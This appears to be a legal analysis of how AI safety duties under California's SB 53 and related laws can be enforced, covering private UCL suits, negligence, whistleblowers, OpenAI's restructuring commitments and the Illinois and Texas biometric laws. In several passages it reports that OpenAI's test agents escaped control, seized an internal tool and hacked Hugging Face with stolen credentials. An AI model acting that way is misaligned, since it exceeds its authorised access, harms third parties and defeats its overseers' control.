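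If one of these states sues over the Hugging Face attack, it will probably have to prove deception or unfairness under its own consumer law. Many of these states' laws resemble the UCL, so a California appellate ruling on OpenAI's safety promises could influence their judges, although it wouldn't bind them. A ruling on SB 53 would be much less useful to those judges, because their states haven't required OpenAI to have a framework.

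## Private lawsuits that reach the same conduct by other laws

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the same attack in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026, seven weeks before Bonta did. LASST can't seek SB 53's penalty, and press accounts of the complaint don't mention that statute. The group instead alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

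The anti-hacking law lets the owner or lessee of a hacked computer system sue for damage or loss. Hugging Face fits that description, but LASST says it knows of no AI agent that has hacked LASST's systems. LASST therefore sued under the UCL, on the theory that breaking the anti-hacking law is an "unlawful" business practice. It also calls OpenAI's conduct "unfair," arguing that the company leaves others to bear the harm from its unsafe decisions.

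California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided "somebody" had to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company. A private right to sue doesn't guarantee a case either, because the company with the clearest claim may have business reasons not to sue, just as an attorney general may have better uses for the office's staff.

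To win, LASST will have to show that OpenAI knowingly caused the break-in. A California law in force since January 2026 bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously, but LASST still has to prove knowledge. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the complaint alleges either actual knowledge or "willful blindness" by employees or officers.

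The complaint's best evidence on this point is its timeline. It alleges that the agents had reached the internet by 26 May and took control of an internal software tool on 26 June. OpenAI took that tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents began using stolen Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. If the timeline is accurate, OpenAI knew something had gone wrong before the attack. But it may not have known that its agents would break into another company, and it has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

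LASST wants an injunction that bars OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorization, including through its agents. It also wants OpenAI to pay LASST's legal fees, but it doesn't ask for damages. Much of the injunction would repeat what the law already requires, but OpenAI would risk punishment for contempt if it disobeyed. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". As of December 2026, there was no publicly reported ruling.

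### How a plaintiff borrows another statute

Lawyers call LASST's method "borrowing," and it works even with statutes that private parties can't enforce directly. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a corporation sued a supermarket chain under the UCL for selling cigarettes to children. The criminal statute that banned those sales gave private parties no right to sue, but the California Supreme Court let the case go ahead because the plaintiff was enforcing the UCL rather than that statute.

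The same court went further in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013). Customers accused the bank of raising account fees without the disclosures that the federal Truth in Savings Act required. Congress had repealed the provision that let customers sue under that act, but the court ruled that they could still borrow its requirements for a UCL claim. A legislature can prevent such borrowing only by actually barring the claim or clearly permitting the conduct, not by leaving out a private right of action.

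Plaintiffs have already sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which is not specific to AI. McGuireWoods (2025) describes a case brought after a ChatGPT user's suicidal conversations with the chatbot, in which the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI effectively practises psychotherapy without a licence.

Suppose a software firm pays $50,000 for access to a new model because the developer's framework promises outside testing before every release. The firm later learns that the developer skipped the test. If the firm could sue under the UCL for a violation of SB 53, it could ask for some of its money back and for an order requiring the test before the next release. SB 53's penalty section doesn't provide for such an order, even for the attorney general. The firm would also have four years to sue, probably longer than the attorney general would have to seek a penalty. A judge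 deciding the case would have to determine what the framework required.

### Does SB 53 forbid borrowing?

The main obstacle is SB 53's exclusivity clause, which requires that an action for a penalty "described in this section" be "brought only by the Attorney General". The software firm would answer that it isn't seeking a penalty. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) also reads the restriction as applying to the civil penalty.

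California's legislature has written much broader restrictions into other laws. Its consumer privacy act, in Civil Code section 1798.150(c), provides that nothing in the act shall "serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law". SB 53 contains no such provision against borrowing. Another law lets only listed public officials bring an "action for a violation of this chapter", according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1748.83*. That restriction is less explicit than the privacy act's but still covers more than actions for penalties.

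The best comparison is probably California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a law on online services that children are likely to use. According to FindLaw, its penalties can be "recovered only in a civil action" by the attorney general, nearly the same wording as SB 53's. But the legislature added a separate provision barring private rights of action under that law or any other. It wouldn't have needed that provision if restricting the penalty to the attorney general were enough to stop private plaintiffs from using violations as the basis for claims under other laws.

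The word "only" still has a purpose if SB 53 allows borrowing. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4* shows that city attorneys and county counsel, as well as the attorney general, can seek penalties under the neighbouring AI Transparency Act, which concerns labels and detection tools for AI-generated content. "Only" prevents these local officials from seeking SB 53's much larger penalty.

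Two general provisions also help the plaintiff. SB 53 makes its duties cumulative with duties under other laws and preserves rights and remedies under existing law. The UCL makes its remedies cumulative with those of other laws "unless otherwise expressly provided", and a developer would have difficulty finding an express exception in SB 53.

The developer's best precedent comes from insurance. California's Unfair Insurance Practices Act doesn't expressly forbid UCL claims, but the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013) that private plaintiffs can't base one directly on a violation of that act. The court had ruled in 1988 that the legislature meant to leave enforcement of the act to the state's insurance commissioner, and plaintiffs couldn't avoid that ruling by bringing the same claim under the UCL. A developer would argue that SB 53 has a single public enforcer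 for similar reasons, and that private suits would take away the attorney general's power to decide that a disputed safety promise isn't worth a lawsuit.

SB 53's history gives this argument some support. Senator Wiener had said that only the attorney general could enforce the bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that amendments had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, partly by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Legislators who made such concessions probably didn't expect to expose the same companies to private suits. The developer could add that SB 53 preserves only *existing* rights, and that nobody had a right to sue over a breach of the framework duty before SB 53 created it.

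The plaintiff still has the better argument. The UCL's ban on unlawful practices existed before SB 53, and courts have long applied it to duties that legislatures created later. Courts give little weight to one senator's description of a bill, and even less when he was describing an earlier version. The insurance rulings are harder to dismiss, but they followed years of private litigation and concerned a specialized regulator with its own procedures for hearing cases. A California court would more likely than not let a plaintiff base a UCL claim on a violation of SB 53, although a trial judge could reasonably decide otherwise.

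If borrowing is allowed, district attorneys and some city attorneys could use the UCL in the same way as private plaintiffs, even though SB 53 keeps them from seeking its own penalty. A city attorney who did so would be enforcing a state statute rather than making a local rule, which answers the objection a developer would raise that SB 53 also blocks new local rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk.

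### Who has lost money or property?

Even if the law allows borrowing, most people who object to a developer's conduct can't sue under it, because Proposition 64 requires them to have lost money or property. The corporation in the cigarette case had lost neither, so its suit would probably fail today on that ground alone.

LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators, other groups and the public about the attack, and it has presented three briefings. Its theory depends on counting staff time as an economic resource. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023). The association objected to an insurer's policy on referring patients to doctors outside its network, and spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding. The court ruled that an organization can sue under the UCL if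 it spends resources, separate from the cost of the lawsuit itself, responding to a practice that threatens a mission it already had.

That gives LASST a real chance, but its facts are weaker than those of the doctors' association, whose members were directly affected by the insurer's policy. LASST exists to make technology safer, so explaining a major AI accident to regulators looks a lot like its normal work. OpenAI could argue that nothing was diverted, or that the briefings were preparation for the lawsuit. It could also argue that if briefings were enough, an advocacy group could sue over anything it disliked just by holding one, which is roughly what voters meant to stop in 2004. LASST would answer that its employees had planned other projects and had to put them aside.

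OpenAI made a similar argument in December 2024, when it asked a federal judge to dismiss a man's UCL claims over the use of YouTube videos to train ChatGPT, partly because he had alleged no economic injury (Mealey's, *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of YouTube UCL Claims, Says Injury, Conduct Lacking*, 2024).

The ruling on LASST's standing will matter for enforcing the framework duty even though LASST doesn't rely on SB 53. If diverted staff time is enough for standing, a watchdog such as the Midas Project could investigate a skipped safeguard, record the hours it took from other work, and sue under the UCL. If the judge rejects the theory, most watchdogs probably won't be able to sue this way, at least until an appeal.

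Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the four nonprofits that sued five AI developers in November also say they diverted resources from planned work. They reportedly do allege violations of SB 53, so their case could produce the first ruling on borrowing from it. But they are asking the court to freeze development of new models, and a judge could refuse such a drastic order without deciding whether any developer violated its framework.

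Customers have a more conventional claim. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label had lost money, even if the locks worked. The software firm that paid $50,000 could make the same argument about a false promise of outside testing. But it would have to show that the promise influenced its purchase, and few buyers read a framework before they buy.

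A competitor could also sue, claiming that it lost sales because a rival saved time by skipping a test. The competitor would have the money and expertise to prove a breach, but suing would invite equally close scrutiny of its own framework.

### Negligence claims over a skipped safety step

People who suffer actual harm can sue for negligence, which doesn't depend on the UCL. A plaintiff normally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the plaintiff's injury. Unlike a private UCL plaintiff, a successful negligence plaintiff can recover damages.

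A statute can make it easier to prove lack of care. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if:

- the defendant violated a statute or regulation
- the violation caused death or injury to a person or property
- the statute was designed to prevent that kind of event
- the injured person belonged to the group the statute was designed to protect

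The defendant can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done. This doctrine, called negligence per se, supplies a standard of care for a negligence claim but does not create a separate right to sue.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for the ability to find unknown software flaws. The developer skips the test, and a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital spends $2 million restoring its systems, and a patient dies because doctors can't see her records. The hospital and the patient's family could argue that the developer broke SB 53 by not following its framework, so the court should presume the developer was negligent.

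The developer would have a good argument that SB 53 wasn't designed to prevent this kind of event, because one death and $2 million in losses fall far short of what the statute counts as a catastrophe. The presumption would fit a catastrophe much better than the smaller accidents that are likely to come first.

Defendants also rarely write the standard that a court uses to judge their care. A company that promised ten tests and ran nine would be presumed negligent, while a competitor that promised three and ran all of them would not. A judge might be reluctant to penalize the more cautious company this way.

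Even without the presumption, the hospital could use the framework as evidence of what the developer considered careful. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a police car collision, the California Supreme Court allowed a jury to consider the police department's safety rules for that purpose. The jury could still decide that reasonable care required more or less than the rules did. The hospital could also quote SB 53's findings, where the legislature wrote that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models". That sounds like negligence law, although a finding doesn't create a duty.

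Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The hospital would have to show that the test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would then have delayed the release or added safeguards, and that the attack would have failed as a result. The developer could reply that the criminal would have used another company's model.

Most negligence cases against OpenAI so far involve people who were harmed more directly. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman who says the company ignored her warnings about a user who was stalking her. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a UCL claim and a negligence claim labelled "Cal. Business Code", so lawyers are apparently already trying to base negligence claims on business statutes.

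The table shows who could probably sue over a skipped safety step, assuming that a court allows borrowing from SB 53.

| Possible plaintiff | UCL claim | Negligence claim |
|---|---|---|
| A customer who relied on the framework when buying | Yes, with proof of reliance | Usually not, because financial loss alone is rarely enough |
| A company whose computers the model damaged | Yes, if it paid for repairs or lost business | Yes, if the missing step would have prevented the damage |
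| A person whom the model helped someone injure | Only with a loss of money or property as well | Yes, with the same proof of causation |
| An advocacy group that diverted staff time | Possibly, after the *Aetna* ruling | No |
| Someone who faced a risk but suffered no loss | No | No |

If a developer skips a test and nothing goes wrong, only customers, competitors and perhaps advocacy groups have a plausible private claim. SB 53's penalty matters most in that situation, because the attorney general doesn't have to prove any loss.

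### What a whistleblower case could decide

A safety employee who sues under SB 53's whistleblower provision has to show that reporting a suspected violation contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

The employee must first have had "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer violated SB 53 or that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An employee can report a danger without mentioning the framework, but one who reports a broken promise in the framework has to mention it, and the court then has to consider what the promise could mean.

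The clause in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute could require extra safeguards for every model with High cybersecurity capability, or only for those that also have long-range autonomy. Suppose another developer's framework has a similar clause. An employee tells the attorney general that the safeguards are missing, and the developer fires her. In court, the developer argues that the model lacked autonomy, so she had no reason to think the company had broken the law.

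The judge could rule for the employee by finding her interpretation reasonable, without deciding whether it was correct. The developer could then keep using the model without the safeguards and owe no penalty. But if the judge found that no reasonable employee could read the clause her way, the judge would come close to deciding that the safeguards weren't required. Whistleblower cases could therefore clarify what a framework doesn't require without establishing what it does.

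California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who refuse to do something that would violate a statute. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), the California Court of Appeal held that an employee relying on this protection must show that the activity would actually have broken the law. If an engineer sued after being fired for refusing to approve a release without a promised test, the judge might have to decide whether the developer's framework required that test.

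These cases may still produce few public rulings. The parties can settle, and many employment contracts require private arbitration, which sets no precedent. The developer could also win by proving that it fired the employee for poor work, and the court might then never rule on the framework.

### How far the attorney general is the only route

Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalty, but others can sue a developer over the same conduct under other laws. LASST has sued over the hacking, injured people can sue over the consequences of a missing safeguard, and customers can sue over a promise that misled them.

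It is less certain whether private plaintiffs can get a court to interpret the framework duty. In California they probably can, but only if a judge lets them borrow that duty for a claim under another law and they have lost money or property, or if an employee's case depends on what the framework required. A watchdog that finds a clear but harmless breach may still have to persuade the attorney general to act.

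The description is more accurate in New York, where the RAISE Act rules out private suits under the act and the general law on business practices has no equivalent of the UCL's "unlawful" branch. In *Schlessinger v. Valspar Corp.* (2013), New York's highest court refused to let customers use the state's deceptive practices law to enforce a statute on maintenance agreements that gave them no right to sue. They had to show deception beyond the violation itself. A customer in New York could therefore sue a developer for misleading buyers about its safety tests, but probably not for skipping them. Illinois's consumer fraud law also mainly covers deceptive and unfair practices, so a private plaintiff there would face a similar problem.

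## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring commitments to two attorneys general

Attorneys general can also negotiate for safety commitments when an AI developer needs something they can withhold. In October 2025, a month after SB 53 became law, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose a change in OpenAI's corporate structure in return for 20 concessions. Some of these go well beyond anything in SB 53.

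### Why OpenAI needed them

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. Because a group as broad as "all of humanity" can't easily sue directors who break this duty, Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains.

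California's attorney general supervises charities too, including those incorporated elsewhere that do business or hold assets in the state. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI cites this power in its opening paragraphs.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to give control of its business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance a public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that ran charitable projects. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the plan, points out that this would have ended nearly all oversight of the business by the attorneys general, because they supervise charities and the charity would no longer have been in charge.

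Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, started a review in October 2024. She disclosed it to the federal court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). If either attorney general had sued to stop the restructuring, OpenAI would have had trouble raising money during the case. The threat of an objection helped produce a major concession before anyone signed an agreement. In May 2025 the company announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, a change Delaware attributes partly to "prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

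Few other developers are open to this kind of pressure. No charity controls Google or Meta, for instance, so an attorney general has no similar power to object when either company reorganizes.

### What OpenAI promised

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the memorandum on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced a Statement of No Objection the next day. The two documents have nearly the same safety terms. The table gives California's version and compares it with SB 53, using "the company" to mean the new public benefit corporation.

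| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' priorities | On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | No rule on what directors may consider |
| Safety committee | A committee of the nonprofit's board oversees how the company develops and deploys models, has an effective approval right over its safety actions, and can require safeguards or halt a release | The framework must describe internal governance, but the developer chooses the arrangements |
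| Committee's chair | The chair doesn't sit on the company's board, but can observe its meetings and receives its safety information | No equivalent |
| Notice of changes | 21 days' written notice to the attorney general before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a cut in its own rights; advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | The developer publishes material changes to its framework within 30 days |
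| Reporting | A public report on the mission at least once a year; nonprofit directors available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter | A public framework and transparency reports; incident reports and risk summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Duration | Until both parties agree in writing to end it | Until the legislature changes the law, though a developer can revise its framework |
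| Remedy for breach | San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes; the memorandum names no penalty | Up to $1 million per violation |

The committee's power to halt a release shows that a negotiated duty can go further than SB 53. Suppose OpenAI's tests put a new model just below a risk threshold, and waiting a month for more tests would cost $500 million in sales. SB 53 provides no penalty for releasing the model if OpenAI's framework allows it. Under the agreements, however, the directors may not consider the lost sales, and the committee can hold the model back "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. If the committee allowed the release for commercial reasons, an attorney general could in principle intervene, because the committee's members owe their duties to the charity.

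Those reasons would be hard to prove. Directors seldom write down that they put revenue first, and the mission is broad enough to justify an early release. A director could sincerely believe that sales pay for the research that will make AI benefit everyone.

Some of the promises are also vague or depend on documents the public can't see. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" issue. Under the memorandum, the committee's authority comes partly from a September 2024 board document that OpenAI hasn't released. The memorandum also relies on a contract between the nonprofit and the company, which OpenAI must give to Bonta's office but not to the public.

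The nonprofit may also not use its powers. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board in September 2026. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

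Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 is the best evidence against Weissman's view. He said the committee had formally requested two delays to model releases, had caused others by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. The public doesn't know which models he meant or what worried the committee, so the delays could have been anything from routine to very important. This information became public because a private plaintiff took OpenAI to trial, not because the agreements required OpenAI to disclose it.

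SB 53 sets stronger requirements for day-to-day safety work than the memorandum, which doesn't name any test that OpenAI must run or specifically require it to report safety incidents. But OpenAI can't end the memorandum on its own, whereas it can rewrite the framework it must follow under SB 53. In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it "a watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework that mostly covers models deployed outside the company. If the new framework is the binding one, OpenAI has narrowed its duties under SB 53 on its own.

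### How California could enforce the agreement

The memorandum is a contract, so Bonta could ask a judge to declare what a promise means or to order OpenAI to keep it. SB 53's penalty section provides for neither remedy. Damages would be much less useful, because the state would struggle to show that it lost money from a breach such as a late annual report.

Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the agreement. The for-profit company has to publish the annual report and make its senior staff available, but it could argue that it promised Bonta nothing. The nonprofit could respond by replacing the company's directors, since it has the power to appoint and remove them. As of September 2026, though, nearly all of the nonprofit's directors were also directors of the company, so they would have been voting on their own removal.

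Bonta's promise not to object is also conditional on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out no material facts. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of labor, philanthropic and civic groups, asked him to revisit the deal because of evidence from the Musk trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). A coalition member said OpenAI increasingly appeared to have withheld important facts. If Bonta agreed, he could argue that his promise no longer held.

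But by then the restructuring was complete and OpenAI had raised another $122 billion. A court would be very reluctant to undo those transactions, so the threat of an objection is much weaker than it was in October 2025. Bonta may regain some leverage if OpenAI sells shares to the public and the sale changes the nonprofit's rights. OpenAI would then have to give him 21 days' notice and pay the reasonable cost of his review, but the memorandum doesn't expressly let him veto the change.

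### Who took part, and whom the terms bind

The negotiations involved the two attorneys general's offices, OpenAI and their advisers. Jennings hired independent lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Bonta cited an investigation of a year and a half and "extensive negotiations with OpenAI."

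Outsiders could write to the attorneys general but had no right to take part. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI replied the next month in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". Musk applied for relator status, which lets a private person sue in the attorney general's name, but Bonta's office refused, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The outsiders may still have influenced the result, since EyesOnOpenAI says it was one of the driving forces behind the investigation.

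OpenAI gave formal notice of the final plan on 10 and 13 October, and the parties signed two weeks later. Neither office is known to have published draft terms for comment, a step New York's DIGIT office would normally have to take before adopting a rule under the RAISE Act. No judge approved the memorandum, so it is closer to an assurance than to a consent judgment.

A private negotiation also lets the parties pursue goals that have little to do with safety. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue, and OpenAI's first promise is to keep its headquarters in California. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before moving either headquarters out of the state, but only "advance notice", with no minimum period, before materially changing the safety committee's authority. Delaware's agreement doesn't include the headquarters promise, so California evidently wanted it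 for itself.

Like an assurance, the memorandum binds only its parties, whereas SB 53 imposes the same basic duty on every large frontier developer.

### After the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack was an obvious occasion to use the memorandum. In its September report, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the requirement that directors consider only the mission on safety issues. The report is hardly neutral, since Tyler Whitmer co-wrote it and his organization, LASST, sued OpenAI later that month. But its doubts are based largely on OpenAI's own disclosures. OpenAI disclosed, for example, that on 27 June its incident responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that stopping the test "was not required".

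That was poor judgment in hindsight, but it probably didn't break the memorandum by itself. The rule applies to directors, and nothing public shows that a director took part in the decision. It also isn't known whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier escapes. If nobody did, the committee had no chance to use its power to require safeguards. An attorney general might then have a claim that the nonprofit's directors failed to supervise the company, but not that they put profits ahead of the mission.

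Bonta doesn't seem to have relied on the memorandum. Neither claim in his November lawsuit is for breach of it, and coverage in Broadband Breakfast, International Business Times UK and The Vanguard USA doesn't mention it. He sued the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, along with the company. He could use the memorandum as evidence, perhaps to argue that OpenAI's promises of oversight were among the assurances that misled the public.

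The information terms don't appear to have helped Bonta much either. OpenAI had to make senior staff available to his office every quarter and had promised "timely information about its operations". Nobody has disclosed whether those meetings took place or what they covered. He still had to serve a subpoena in September. A general promise of timely information probably doesn't entitle his office to internal logs or messages, while a subpoena can demand specific documents.

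He also had little reason to add a contract claim to the November suit. The claim would have brought no civil penalty and would have required evidence of what the directors knew and considered. The UCL and nuisance claims already let him ask for a court order. The memorandum preserves each side's rights in other litigation, so suing under those laws didn't breach it. If discovery shows that directors knew about the escapes and kept the tests running for commercial reasons, he could still sue over the memorandum. California generally allows four years to sue on a written contract, compared with the one year he probably has to seek a penalty under SB 53.

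## Biometric privacy in Illinois and Texas: private suits against attorney general suits

The framework laws are too new to show how enforcement by an attorney general alone works over many years. Biometric privacy is probably the closest comparison. Illinois and Texas have had similar laws on fingerprints and face scans since 2008 and 2009, but Illinois lets individuals sue over violations, while Texas leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

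### Similar duties, different enforcers

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), a company that wants someone's fingerprint or face scan must first tell the person in writing that it is collecting the data, why, and for how long, and must get a signed release. *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (Duffy, Ortiz and Moore, 2026) adds that the company needs a public policy on deleting the data and must protect it with reasonable care.

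Illinois's biometric privacy law (*740 ILCS 14/20*) allows "any person aggrieved" by a violation to sue. A plaintiff who wins can recover $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, or the actual loss if that is higher. The plaintiff can also recover legal fees and ask for an injunction.

Texas's Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act (CUBI) also requires a company to inform people and get their consent before capturing their biometric data for a commercial purpose, but it doesn't require written notice or a signed release. Under the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*, the attorney general may sue to recover a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation.

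That sentence lacks the word "only", which SB 53 has. But in its guidance, *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act*, the Texas Attorney General's office claims "exclusive authority" to enforce the law. A 2023 bill in the Texas Legislature would have let "an individual affected by a violation" sue for the penalty as well, which suggests its sponsor thought individuals couldn't already do so. The current statute doesn't include that right.

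The table compares what the two laws have produced. Illinois doesn't appear to publish an official count of BIPA suits or settlements, so its entries are rough. Plaintiffs still frequently bring new claims, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Known lawsuits | Hundreds at least | Two, both from 2022 |
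| Appellate rulings | Many, including several from the state's highest court | None known on what the duty requires |
| Known settlements | Many, including $650 million from Facebook | $1.4 billion from Meta and $1.375 billion from Google |

### How unsigned forms could cost $500 million

In 2014, a 14-year-old named Alexander Rosenbach scanned his thumb to collect a season pass at a Six Flags amusement park in Illinois. His mother sued on his behalf because the company hadn't explained in writing what it would do with the thumbprint or asked for a signed release. Six Flags argued that he couldn't sue because he had suffered no actual injury.

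The Illinois Supreme Court disagreed in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corporation* (2019). Chief Justice Karmeier wrote that the violation "in itself is sufficient" for a lawsuit. He reasoned that the act gives people control over their biometric data, and that a company takes that control away when it skips the notice and release.

Two more rulings in February 2023 made these cases much more valuable. In *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers*, about a trucking company's fingerprint time clock, the court gave plaintiffs five years to sue instead of the one year that applies to some other privacy claims, which the company had wanted. In *Cothron v. White Castle*, a case against a hamburger chain, the court had to decide whether a company violates the act every time it scans someone without consent or only the first time.

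The act forbids a company from collecting biometric data unless it "first" gets consent, and White Castle argued that "first" refers to a single moment. According to the Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau's *2023 Case Report* (2023), the court read "first" as requiring consent before collection, so every later scan without consent created a new claim. The vote was 4–3, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023). The dissenters thought a person loses control of a fingerprint only once.

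The table shows what an employer could owe for negligent collection, at $1,000 per violation, if its 200 workers scan their fingerprints twice a day, 250 days a year, without having signed a release. The amount depends on how a court counts violations and how far back the workers can sue.

| What counts | Number | Possible damages |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker | 200 | $200,000 |
| Each scan in the last year | 100,000 | $100 million |
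| Each scan in the last five years | 500,000 | $500 million |

Damages in the White Castle case were estimated at more than $17 billion. The majority acknowledged the problem but said the legislature should deal with it. Damages under the act are discretionary, so a judge could have awarded much less.

The legislature responded about 18 months later. Since August 2024, a person can recover at most once when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data by the same method. The same limit applies to repeated disclosures of the data to the same recipient. The employer's liability in the example would return to $200,000 for collecting the fingerprints, and it could owe another $200,000 if it had also sent them to a payroll company without consent.

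The amendment didn't specify whether the new limit applied to lawsuits that had already begun. Most trial judges, including at least three in federal court, decided that it didn't, according to Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*. On 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, ruled in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that it did. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that the railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 per scan, he could have sought $7.5 million, but with one recovery for all the scans, he could get at most $5,000.

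The court reasoned that the legislature had changed the section on damages and left the section on companies' duties alone. Illinois law generally applies a change in remedies to pending cases, but not a change in people's rights and duties.

State judges can still reject that view, because the Seventh Circuit was only predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule. No Illinois appellate court had addressed the question when the law firm Thompson Coburn published *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*. The ruling could also move some cases to state court, where judges don't have to follow it. Duffy and colleagues point out that federal courts can hear some of these cases only if enough money is at stake, and that one recovery per person may be too little.

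### Texas sued after private plaintiffs had settled

Texas's biometric statute took effect in its current place in the code in April 2009, but there is no known case under it until the state sued in 2022, nearly 13 years later. The gap may be about two decades, since *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas* (JURIST, 2024) dates the act to 2001, probably because an earlier version stood elsewhere in the code. The attorney general's office doesn't seem to have settled any cases before then either, because when Attorney General Ken Paxton announced the Meta deal in July 2024, his office called it both the first lawsuit and the first settlement under the law.

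The Meta case concerned Tag Suggestions, a Facebook feature that recognized people in photos and suggested their names. Illinois users had already sued over it, and the company agreed in 2020 to pay them $650 million. It discontinued the feature in 2021, and Texas sued the next year, according to The Texas Lawbook.

Google's cases followed a similar order. In 2022 the company agreed to pay $100 million to settle an Illinois class action over the way Google Photos grouped faces, and Texas sued it later that year. This doesn't prove that the Illinois cases caused the Texas ones, but by 2022 any attorney general could see from the Illinois cases, which private lawyers had funded, that such claims were worth a great deal of money.

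Meta settled with Texas weeks before the scheduled trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Platforms to Pay $1.4B to Settle Texas Lawsuit* (2024). The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Meta agreed to pay the $1.4 billion over five years and admitted no wrongdoing. A spokesperson said the company looked forward to investing more in Texas, possibly in data centers, according to Claims Journal's *Meta to Pay $1.4B to Settle Texas Facial Recognition Data Lawsuit* (2024). There is no public evidence that those investments were part of the deal, whereas OpenAI's memorandum included its promise to keep its headquarters in California.

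Google settled with Texas in May 2025 for $1.375 billion. The deal also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing, so it isn't clear how much of the money was for biometric data.

No published Texas decision appears to explain what CUBI's notice and consent duty requires. Any rulings the trial judges made wouldn't be precedents.

A company trying to estimate its own exposure still can't tell from the size of the Meta settlement what counts as a "violation". The $1.4 billion equals the maximum penalty of $25,000 for each of 56,000 violations, yet Texas had accused Meta of capturing biometric data "billions of times". Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether the parties counted photos, faces or users, or just agreed on a number.

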